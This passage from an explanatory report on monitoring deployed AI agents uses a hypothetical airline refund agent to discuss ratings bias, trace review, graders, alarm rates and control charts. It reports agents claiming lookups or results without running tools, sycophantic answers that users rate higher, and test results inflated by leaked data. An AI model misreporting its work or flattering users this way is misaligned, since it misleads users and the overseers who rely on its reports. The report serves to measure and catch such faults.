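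Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, but most of the loss there occurred as soon as replies were slower than the fastest tenth. People used to quick answers may notice smaller delays. Neither result measures how many users left unhappy, because users also stop asking when they have a complete answer.

On the French site, stored answers shown all at once won 29% of the votes that picked a winner, while the same text won 57% when it appeared gradually. If the airline starts storing common answers to save money, its customers may rate them lower even though the wording hasn't changed.

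### Trading speed for quality

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before they answer. More reasoning can help a great deal. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model that had to decide when to stop chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases with reasoning on and in 74 with it off. But 99.8% of answers arrived within ten seconds at low effort, compared with 91.1% at high effort. If the airline's agent had the same delays and a ten-second timeout on each model call, about 31% of refunds that need four calls would hit the limit at high effort, compared with fewer than 1% at low effort.

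The highest effort setting isn't a safe default either. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that it cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that models solved at every level. Some models also failed tasks at high effort that they had solved at a lower one, although repeated runs suggest that chance could account for this. Turning reasoning off could also raise costs. Without it, one model made 21.5 calls on easy tasks instead of 5.4, and cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort.

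Sun and colleagues started at the lowest effort and raised it only after a check showed that the answer was wrong. This did at least as well as always using the highest effort, but it depends on a reliable check. The airline has one for refund amounts, because a program can compare them with the fare rules before the airline pays them. It has no equally good check for visa advice.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code shows how reducing delays can make an agent seem worse to users. At high effort, the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks, so the company made it the default on March 4, 2026. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on April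 7 the company reversed the change, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". The change had lowered the effort for everyone who kept the default, although the worst delays had affected only some requests.

The change that accidentally kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning was also meant to reduce delay. The deletions altered the history on every turn, so it no longer matched the provider's cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster. A chart of uncached tokens per turn might have exposed the bug sooner than complaints about forgetfulness did. The bug and the lower effort setting overlapped from March 26 to April 7, so the date of a complaint from that period doesn't show which one caused it.

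The airline could use several limits instead of one. It might show a progress message after ten seconds, offer a member of staff after 45, and hand over the conversation after two minutes or 20 model calls. These figures are invented, and the airline should adjust them to how long its successful tasks take. If a payment call times out, retrying it can cause a double refund, so the agent should look up the payment first.

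### Faster, slower and longer

An agent can get faster by skipping required work. If the airline's agent stopped looking up the fare rules, it would save one model call and one tool call, and the refund would take 6.2 seconds instead of 8, which would appear as a 22% improvement on a chart of response times. The airline should plot the number of required lookups per change alongside the response time.

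An agent can also appear slower because its work has changed. Suppose simple seat changes take eight seconds and family rebookings take 40. If rebookings grow from 10% to 20% of requests, the average rises from 11.2 to 14.4 seconds with no change in the agent. Comparing times within each kind of request avoids mistaking this shift for a slowdown. It also helps when comparing the agent before and after a new version, since customers may bring harder problems once they learn that the agent can solve them.

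Long runs are poor evidence of autonomy. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. It interprets the growth partly as a sign that users were trusting the agent with more ambitious work. But it also calls duration an imperfect measure, because a better model may finish the same work sooner and sub-agents can work in parallel. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled, which may reflect the change in users more than any change in the agent.

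A long turn may also consist mostly of waiting. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the 99th percentile of tool time per request was 34.4 minutes, compared with 13.6 minutes for model time. An airline agent that spends 40 minutes retrying a broken payment system has made no more decisions than one that issues a refund in eight seconds. The airline would measure autonomy better by counting the state-changing actions the agent takes between human decisions.

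## Reading user behaviour: ratings, corrections and abandonment

A trace shows how long a customer waited, but often not whether she got what she wanted. The airline has to look at how she reacted to find that out. Explicit signals, such as a star rating, are ones she gives on purpose to judge the agent. Implicit signals are much more common, and the airline has to infer them from what she does next.

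### What each signal may mean

Every one of these signals can have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Possible fault | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rating | The answer was wrong or useless | She dislikes the fare rules | Compare the outcome with the rules |
| Rephrased request | The agent misunderstood her | Her first message left something out | Read the first message without the later ones |
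| Correction | The agent got a fact wrong | The customer is mistaken | Compare both versions with the booking |
| Repeated attempt | The first attempt failed | She wants the same change for a second passenger | Match the passenger as well as the booking |
| Request for a person | The agent can't help | She never wanted to deal with software | See whether she asked before the agent's first answer |
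| Edit to the result | The agent chose badly | She prefers an aisle seat but hadn't said so | See whether the edit fixes an error or expresses a taste |
| Later reversal | The change was wrong | Her plans changed | Look up the reason and the rules in force at the time |
| Abandonment | She gave up | She had her answer | Check the booking and her later calls and emails |
| Falling use | Customers have lost confidence | It is the low season | Compare with passenger numbers and calls to staff |

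Requests to speak to a person are especially ambiguous. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) notes that some customers resent dealing with automation at all. Its survey data suggest that customers strongly dislike being passed to someone who knows nothing about their case. A low rating after such a transfer may be a reaction to the handover, so the airline should compare transfers that include a summary with those that don't.

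Abandonment is even harder to interpret because the customer says nothing. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020), which uses messages from a telecommunications company, notes that chat customers can leave a queue silently and that conversations may include long silences. If the airline counts every ten-minute silence as abandonment, it will count people who are looking for a passport. It can choose a better cut-off by measuring how often customers come back after silences of different lengths.

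An abandoned conversation is sometimes the only visible sign that an agent has failed. In a test conversation from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a simulated customer wanted to return boots bought nine months earlier. The agent said it would pull up the account, but never wrote the marker that would have run the lookup. It announced a lookup or a check in seven consecutive replies without running any tool. The customer complained, then left. No tool call failed, so an error count would have stayed at zero. The airline could check for this fault by searching its traces for replies that promise a lookup but have no matching tool call.

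Tone alone is a poor guide to whether a customer is objecting, so the grader in *SWE-WhatIf* must also consider what the agent had just done. "Finally! Now do the return flight" sounds angry but is only the next request. Objections are also routine in some work. Baumann and colleagues found a high rate among programmers, and it was much the same regardless of how much of the code the agent was writing, so a change from the usual rate is more informative than the rate itself.

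Automated counts of complaints need a second check. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a language model extracted 29,896 apparent episodes of misalignment from programming sessions, and a second pass rejected 46% of them. In some of these, the model had flagged behaviour the developer hadn't objected to, and in others it had attributed a fault to the agent without access to the files needed to confirm it. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes to be genuine. An airline that skipped the second pass might count almost twice as many complaints as it should.

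Even genuine complaints seldom show how the story ended. In the same study, only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution.

### Who leaves a rating

Suppose 1,000 of the airline's 10,000 weekly conversations fail, and every failure disappoints the customer. If 6% of disappointed customers and 1% of satisfied ones leave a rating, the airline receives 60 negative ratings and 90 positive ones. Forty percent of its ratings are negative, although only 10% of its conversations failed.

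Let *f* be the share of conversations that fail, and let *k* be how many times more likely disappointed customers are to leave a rating. The negative share of ratings is

q = k·f / (k·f + 1 − f)

Solving for the failure rate gives

f = q / (q + k·(1 − q)) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 6 × 0.60) = 10%

The answer depends heavily on *k*, which the ratings alone can't reveal. All the failure rates below are compatible with 40% negative ratings.

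| Disappointed customers' likelihood of rating, compared with satisfied ones | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |
| Six times as likely | 10% |
| Ten times as likely | 6% |

Chance adds uncertainty. With 60 negatives in 150 ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the negative share is 33% to 48%. Even if the airline knew *k* was exactly 6, the failure rate could be from 7% to 13%.

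Ratings can also be biased towards satisfied customers. In the customer chats studied in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018), 83.78% of sessions had no survey result. Among the rest, 45% of customers said they were very satisfied and 14% very dissatisfied. Customers could leave without answering, so a survey at the end of a chat may miss people who gave up halfway.

The airline can estimate *k* by having staff check a random sample of all conversations, rated or unrated. If 50 of 500 failed, *f* is about 10%, and the first formula gives a *k* of 6. Chance variation in those 50 failures alone means *k* could be between about 4.5 and 8. The airline also needs a new estimate whenever it changes how it asks for ratings. If it starts showing a rating button after every successful refund, and the share of satisfied customers who respond doubles to 2%, it will receive 180 positive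 ratings and 60 negative ones. The negative share will drop from 40% to 25% even though the agent hasn't changed.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) proposes a statistical correction. It cites a deployed system whose quality was estimated at 34% from raw ratings and 83% after correction, though the latter figure comes from an earlier disclosure of the same method. For their own test, Morandi and Viswanathan took public AI answers that GPT-4 had already graded, hid the grades, and simulated users who were more likely to respond when disappointed. Of the answers, 62.5% were good, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. Adjusting for the mix of topics raised the estimate only to 36%, because disappointed users were still overrepresented within each topic. Adding assumptions about response rates raised it to 55%, with a range of 38%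 to 72%.

Morandi and Viswanathan say an operator can infer these assumptions from its own feedback counts. That is doubtful, because the airline receives fewer negative ratings than positive ones even though disappointed customers are six times as likely to respond. Wrong assumptions can also make the corrected figure less accurate than the plain average. When the simulated users responded equally often whether pleased or not, the corrected figure was off by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

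### The dispute over feedback in conversations

Because ratings are scarce, researchers have tried to learn from the complaints people make while talking to a model, but they disagree about how useful these complaints are.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. More than half of these later messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative. Users rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, supplied a correction or asked for something missing. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading, because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused.

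Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini wrote two kinds of replacement for answers that had drawn a complaint. One kind was based only on the user's original request, and the other also drew on the criticised answer and the complaint. They trained two small models on each kind, using 20,000 conversations at a time from each collection.

Training on the complaint-based answers gave better scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, and almost the same score in the fourth. It gave worse scores in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the actual requests less closely.

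Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful but model graders fail to recognise the improvement it brings. They collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations, using a model to remove those that reflected only one user's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. The filter removed about half of the complaints it examined. A model then revised each criticised answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it, and a stronger model judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

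In a further test, they selected the cases where the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem and the other had not. They then asked the stronger model which revision was better, this time without showing it the complaint.

| Model making the revisions | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | How often the grader preferred the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (Gemini 3 Flash) | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 cases |
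| Small (Qwen3-8B) | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 cases |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the grader was drawn to better style and formatting even when the original fault remained.

But these figures depend on the grader's judgement of what counts as fixed. When the researchers labelled 63 of the real-conversation revisions by hand, their labels agreed only weakly with the grader's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24. Kappa is 0 when labels agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. It can be low partly because almost all the labels are the same, but 0.24 is still a poor basis for precise percentages. The same judgements determined which cases went into the last column, so the grader may sometimes have been right to prefer the supposedly unfixed answer. Revisions also have an advantage in this test because they were written to satisfy the complaints it checks.

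Don-Yehiya and colleagues have firmer evidence from answers in which they planted known errors. For example, they removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive users, so that it would delete every user. In this experiment, kappa was 0.81, and feedback raised the large model's repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. When only the revision made with feedback had repaired the error, the grader preferred it just 54.6% of the time. A model wrote the complaints, so they were probably clearer than many real ones.

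The two papers are compatible because they tested different uses of feedback. Liu and colleagues examined whether training on old complaints improves a model's answers to other questions, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined whether a complaint helps a model repair the answer it concerns, without training. If a customer asks "Why $360?", the airline has a good reason to recheck her refund immediately, but not yet to retrain the agent. To find out whether a revision worked, the airline should check the amount paid instead of asking a model which reply reads better.

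### When customers like a wrong answer

A customer who asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket may give one star to an agent that correctly refuses and five to one that pays her anyway. Ratings are useful for measuring whether people are pleased, but the agent's decisions still need to be checked against the fare rules.

People may also prefer answers that flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 people read about disputes in which an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong. Those shown an AI answer that took the user's side rated its quality about 9% higher than those shown an answer that agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. The flattering version again got ratings about 9%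 higher, and people trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. It also left them more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, from putting accuracy first to agreeing with almost anything. Two hundred people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the model without special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version still got 81.9% of questions right, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering version.

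Because the ratings and the accuracy scores come from different tasks, the study doesn't show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The accuracy-first version may simply have sounded colder. Extra flattery didn't raise ratings above those of the uninstructed model, which was already quite agreeable. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also found that, in most conditions, people thought balanced support was warmer than heavy flattery.

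Ratings from ordinary use show a similar problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution fantasy or scripting every message to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

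Ratings fell well below average, however, when the conversation showed that the user had acted against their own values or judgement, often with regret. They stayed above average when the user had adopted a false belief, usually without noticing. A user who doesn't know about a harm has no reason to mark the conversation down. Sharma and colleagues caution that people chose which conversations to rate, and that nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

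Automatic graders can have the same blind spot. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a grading rule that passes a call if the customer's experience was positive or neutral, with no sign of dissatisfaction at the end, so the mistaken $360 refund would pass. Tuning the agent to please customers could make it worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. The airline should report ratings separately for requests the agent had to refuse, so that the agent doesn't look worse for following the rules.

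### Falling use

People who are disappointed with an agent may stop using it, and its quality score can then stay the same or rise. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) illustrates this with simulated groups of 167 employees who had access to an AI tool for about five months.

| Simulated group | What happened | Share of tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Nearly everyone became a regular user | 69.5% |
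| Declining | Use fell to about 1% of its early level | 69.5% |
| Unaware | A third of employees never tried the tool | 69.7% |

The success rate covers only the tasks people bring to the tool, so it is almost identical in all three groups. Employees who never tried the tool leave no entries in the log, so finding them requires a list of everyone with access. Young designed the simulations and the warning thresholds together, and he acknowledges that nobody has validated the thresholds on real organisations. The example shows that a quality score can miss a collapse in use, but not how often this happens.

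Suppose the airline's agent handles 8,000 conversations a week about simple requests, of which 97.5% succeed, and 2,000 about family rebookings, of which 60% succeed. The overall success rate is 90%. Customers hear that the agent is bad at rebookings, and 1,500 of the families start phoning instead. The success rate then rises to 95% (8,100 of 8,500 conversations) because most of the customers the agent served worst have stopped using it. Plotting the success rate alongside the number of conversations of each kind and the number of calls to staff would reveal the change.

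Falling use can also be a good sign. If the airline starts rebooking passengers automatically when it cancels a flight, fewer of them will need to write in. Similarly, Young notes that people who have successfully handed over a task to a scheduled agent start it by hand less often, which looks just like abandonment. The airline should therefore count completed rebookings as well as conversations. Customers may also keep using a poor agent if the telephone queue is an hour long, so steady use doesn't prove that they are satisfied.

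### "Did not come back" and "problem solved"

Customers stop writing when the agent has solved their problem, but also when they have given up. Silence therefore does not by itself show that the agent succeeded, although service teams often want to treat it as success because it is easy to count.

Suppose the agent solves the problems of 9,000 out of 10,000 customers. Within a week, 450 of the customers it helped return about something else, and 400 of the 1,000 it didn't help return with the same problem. In a later week the agent solves just as many problems, but its replies to the customers it doesn't help are so discouraging that only 100 of them try again.

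| | Ordinary week | Discouraging week |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, customer did not return | 8,550 | 8,550 |
| Solved, customer returned about something else | 450 | 450 |
| Failed, customer returned | 400 | 100 |
| Failed, customer did not return | 600 | 900 |
| Share who did not come back | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Share of problems solved | 90% | 90% |

In the ordinary week, the two measures are close only because their errors nearly cancel out, with 600 failures counted as successes and 450 successes counted as failures. In the discouraging week, the share who did not come back improves by three points even though the service gets worse.

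Vendors' figures have a similar weakness. Young found that vendors report their customer-service agents resolving roughly 40% to 85% of cases without human help, but define "resolved" inconsistently. If a vendor counts every conversation that didn't reach a person as resolved, its figure will include the customer with the boots.

The airline can improve the return measure by matching contacts by booking and type of request, and by including phone calls, emails and visits to the airport desk. The measure will still miss customers who give up entirely. For refunds and booking changes, the airline can measure success directly by checking that the final booking and payment match both the customer's request and the rules. Questions about visas or baggage leave no such record, so the airline could ask a random sample of customers after their trip whether the advice was right, and follow up with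 those who don't reply.

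## Estimating quality and deciding when to raise an alarm

Ratings, complaints and silences suggest which conversations to examine, but a person or software still has to judge whether the agent handled them correctly. The airline's staff can't read 10,000 conversations a week, so they review a sample and leave the rest to software.

### Choosing traces for review

To estimate how often the agent fails, the airline needs a random sample. A random sample can also turn up faults that nobody thought to search for. The calculation behind the rule of three also gives the number of random traces, *n*, that the airline needs for a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects 0.5% of tasks:

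0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

The airline therefore needs 598 traces if reviewers recognise the fault every time it appears, but 1,497 if they notice it in only 40% of cases.

A random sample contains few of the rare, expensive cases, so the airline should also review conversations with large refunds, blocked actions or other warning signs. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of anomalies in agents' runs, samples common and rare categories separately so that its human audit doesn't consist mostly of frequent, easy cases.

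The extra cases distort the average, so the airline has to weight each trace by the number of conversations it represents. Suppose it reviews 200 conversations from a risky group and 200 from the rest.

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Faulty | Each reviewed trace stands for | Estimated faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| All others | 9,000 | 200 | 2 | 45 | 90 |

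The weighted fault rate is 240 in 10,000, or 2.4%, whereas the unweighted rate would be 32 in 400, or 8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the second row, where two faulty traces are consistent with anywhere from about 25 to 320 faulty conversations in that group. An airline that shrinks its ordinary sample to read more risky cases will therefore have a less precise estimate of its overall error rate.

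The weights work only if the airline records each trace's chance of selection, as *Harness-Bench* (2026) does for the agent runs it samples. A reviewer who swaps a dull trace for a more interesting one makes the recorded chances wrong.

### Reviewers, rules, detectors and graders

Careful human review is slow. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which covers agents in industrial workflows, reviewers took about 8 to 12 minutes per run. At that speed, reviewing 598 traces would take 80 to 120 hours, though a simple refund should be quicker to check.

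People also disagree. In *OpenClawBench*, two people agreed in 118 of 140 cases (84%) on whether a run was anomalous. Agreeing on the cause is harder. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of reviewers blamed the same part of the system for a failure 66.1% of the time, but the same step only 40.3%.

Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) had three people label 100 runs. They agreed closely (kappa 0.88), but they had only task descriptions to judge by, such as "Event deleted". Gurram also wrote a program that recomputed the correct tool results. Its labels differed from the reviewers' majority label on 18 runs, and the recomputed results supported the program in 16 of them and the reviewers in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. The airline's reviewers therefore need the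 booking and payment records next to the conversation.

Model graders are faster, but their quality varies with the instructions. In the same study, the kappa between graders and people ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of model and prompt. Graders can also miss a real deterioration. When Gurram replaced one detail in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London, the program measured a rise of 22 percentage points in the error rate, while a panel of three graders with the same task descriptions as the people measured a rise of 2.5 points. The experiments with user complaints also showed that a grader may prefer a reply that leaves the original fault in place.

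Fixed rules do best where the software can calculate the right answer. The rules in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) recompute an agent's total from the tool results it received and check that it made every required call. Dubey compared them with a statistical detector, which learns the pattern of healthy runs and adds up departures from it. The table also includes a model grader, which Dubey tested on a different set of cases.

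| Method | Cost and delay | Failures caught | False alarms on good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | Minutes per trace, usually after the event | Depends on the records shown | Depends on the reviewer |
| Fixed rules | Almost nothing; Gurram's took 7 millionths of a second per run | 60%, or 96% with the check for required calls | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical detector | Under a thousandth of a second per step | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
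| Model grader | One extra model call per check | 55% | 5% |

Dubey wrote the rules after inspecting failures in these runs, then tested them unchanged on 120 new runs. The rules caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms, this time on 64 good runs. But with no false alarms in 127 good runs across both sets, the true rate could still be about 2.4%, which would mean more than 200 false alarms a week at the airline.

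The methods also miss different faults. The grader caught every run in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the runs with corrupted tool results. The detector caught all the runs with corrupted tool results. But the detector needs recalibrating for each deployment. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Dubey tested mostly small models and introduced the faults deliberately, so an operator should expect different figures.

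The $360 refund shows why an airline might combine methods. A fixed rule can calculate that one seat costs $180, but only after something has identified from the customer's message that she wanted to cancel one seat. A model could extract the number of seats, and a program could then do the arithmetic.

Human labels can also correct a grader's estimate. Suppose a grader marks 6% of 10,000 conversations as faulty. Staff read a random sample of 400 from the full 10,000 and find 20 faulty (5%), while the grader marked 28 of the same 400 (7%). The grader's rate is two percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 4%. If the grader and the staff disagreed on 12 of the 400, the confidence interval is about a fifth narrower than with the human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026)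 combines human and grader labels in this way to raise alarms sooner. In its tests on a question-answering model, the false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target.

### Helping reviewers find the decisions that mattered

Long traces need some preparation before people can review them well. A failed run in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, averages 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. A model first proposes a few places where the run may have gone wrong, and a person checks each one against the trace and can move or reject it. Reviewers may then look only at the places the model proposed. In *LongRCA Bench*, a model supplied factual summaries to help people navigate but offered no opinion on the cause. In *Annotrace* (2026), a workbench for this sort of review, the operator writes questions that both people and models answer for each step.

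Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, try to find the decisions that a user would want to verify. Their software groups a trace into units, each with a request, the agent's actions and its response, and links each unit to the original text. A model then reads the organised version and lists the decisions to check. They tested this on 100 real programming sessions in which a user had objected to something, cutting each one off before the objection. Eight models had to predict the disputed decision and point to the evidence.

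The organised version helped all eight models find the evidence. Their hit rates rose from 34–55% to 37–61%, so even the best model missed it in about four sessions out of ten. With the ordinary trace, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of sessions and 42% on the longest third, where reviewers need the most help.

Sun, Yan and colleagues also built the method into the programming agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, it revealed that a test of a live connection had only reused a stored reply. In another, it traced an apparent improvement to test data that had leaked into training. These cases don't measure whether people who use the method make better decisions.

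### How many alarms are real

Suppose 50 of the airline's 10,000 weekly tasks are faulty, and an automatic check catches 90% of the faulty tasks and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It raises 45 true alarms and 0.02 × 9,950 = 199 false ones, so only 45 of 244 alarms, or 18%, are real. In general, if *b* is the share of faulty tasks, *s* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

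Because good tasks are so much more common than faulty ones, the false-alarm rate has a large effect.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 10 | 82% |

Reviewing 244 alarms a week at ten minutes each would take about 41 hours, or one full-time job. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that security analysts who face thousands of alerts a day routinely miss the important ones. They recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily, and running a check that needs little computing on everything and a more intensive one only on flagged cases. Anthropic used this two-stage approach to cut the extra computing needed for one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1%.

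The airline could pass its 244 alarms to a model grader with the error rates Dubey measured. If the grader's errors are independent of the first check's, about 25 true and 10 false alarms would remain. Staff could review these in six hours, and 71% would be real. But the grader would also discard 20 real faults.

Many checks produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. If a review costs $8 and catching a fault saves $180, reviewing a case pays whenever the chance of a fault is above 8/180, or 4.4%. If catching the fault saves only $20, the chance must be above 40%. The airline should therefore set different thresholds for different actions.

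### When accurate predictions don't help

An alarm is useful only if acting on it improves the outcome. Gurram tested a runtime monitor that stopped an agent from answering after its second tool error, or when its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the share of tasks with wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But the monitor withheld answers on 33.5% of tasks. Withholding the same share at random would have cut wrong answers to 55.8% × (1 − 0.335), or 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from the monitor's choice of which answers to withhold.

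Even those 4 points are doubtful, because they depend on a crude text match for correctness. When Gurram rescored the runs with the program that recomputes results, the monitor had withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the unmonitored agent had got 100 of them wrong. The same number of tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 that the agent got wrong. Some of this gap may be variation between runs, and the study used simulated tools and models that are now old. Still, an airline's agent will give fewer wrong answers if it hands more conversations to staff, even at random, so the airline should compare any such monitor with random handovers at the same rate.

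Interrupting an agent can also do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (*The Intervention Paradox*, 2026) trained a small model to predict failures during a run. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it scored a random failing case higher than a random successful one 94% of the time. When the model predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On one set of questions, the best version of this intervention left one agent's success rate at 70% and cut another's from 64% to 38.5%.

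The interruptions rescued some runs that would have failed, but spoiled others that would have succeeded. If *p* is the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it spoils, then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

and the intervention helps only if p > d / (r + d). On simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time in a trial run. The intervention rescued about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes, so the threshold was 82%. Intervention did help there, but by only 2.8 points in the full test.

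The airline's agent fails in 10% of conversations. If an intervention rescued 30% of the failures and spoiled 5% of the successes, the success rate would fall by 1.5 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues advise running 50 tasks with and without the intervention before using it. At the airline's failure rate, 50 tasks would include only about five failures, too few to estimate *r* well, so the airline would need a larger trial.

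An alarm may also have a high AUROC just because it recognises hard tasks. In the airline example, the agent fails on 2.5% of 8,000 simple requests and 40% of 2,000 family rebookings. An alarm that flagged every rebooking would catch 800 of the 1,000 failures and have an AUROC of 0.83, although it couldn't tell a successful rebooking from a failed one. To separate recognising failed runs from recognising hard tasks, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same task by the same model. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends the same comparison, and adds that operators should judge an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

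Dubey's fixed rules pass that test. When a run broke a rule, the software returned the agent to an earlier step with a message identifying the rule. This repaired 45% of 55 wrong runs, compared with 16% for a plain retry, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%. It spoiled no successful runs, because the rules hadn't flagged any.

### Control charts and repeated looks

A rise in the error rate can mean that the agent or something around it has changed, even if no single case looks alarming. A control chart plots the rate over time, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. If reviewers usually reject 3% of 1,200 refunds, the customary limits are

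3% ± 3 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,200), or about 1.5% to 4.5%

The airline usually sees 36 rejections a week and would investigate a week with 54 or more. It should also investigate a week with 18 or fewer, since the reviewers may have stopped paying attention.

Such a chart is slow to reveal small changes. If the true rate rises to 3.5%, or 42 rejections a week, it takes about 25 weeks on average to cross the upper limit. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses:

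Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 39)

Here xₜ is the number of rejections in week *t*, and 39 is halfway between 36 and 42. If the airline raises an alarm when the sum reaches 24, it will detect the same rise after about eight weeks on average. Either method should produce a false alarm about a rise less than once in five years.

Both methods need a baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed one may not suit agents that learn or inputs that adapt to them. The airline's customers also ask for different things in August and November. But if the airline keeps updating its baseline to match recent weeks, it may come to treat a slow decline as normal.

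Testing the same data repeatedly causes many false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is 64%. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined the common practice of comparing recent results with a baseline after every new observation. At a nominal 5% level, this method raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

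A sequential test lets the airline check results continuously. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong when the agent is healthy, and the airline wants to detect a rise to 3%. It starts with a score of 1. Each wrong refund multiplies the score by 0.03/0.01, or 3, and each correct one by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The airline raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20. If the agent stays healthy, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the airline checks. Four wrong refunds in the first 100 bring the score to about 11, and five bring it to about 35. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a version that works within a single run, using a score for each step. In practice the operator has to estimate the healthy and faulty rates, which weakens the guarantee.

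The grader may also change, for example when its provider updates the model. *Who Drifted* checks for this with a separate stream of anchor cases. If the airline has its grader rescore the same 200 old conversations every week and the scores change, the grader has changed. The airline can check the agent by running a fixed set of requests several times and recording the prompt and model versions with the results, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends. If those results stay steady while live results get worse, the cause is more likely to be new kinds of request or a change in the airline's other systems.

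### Comparing versions and groups

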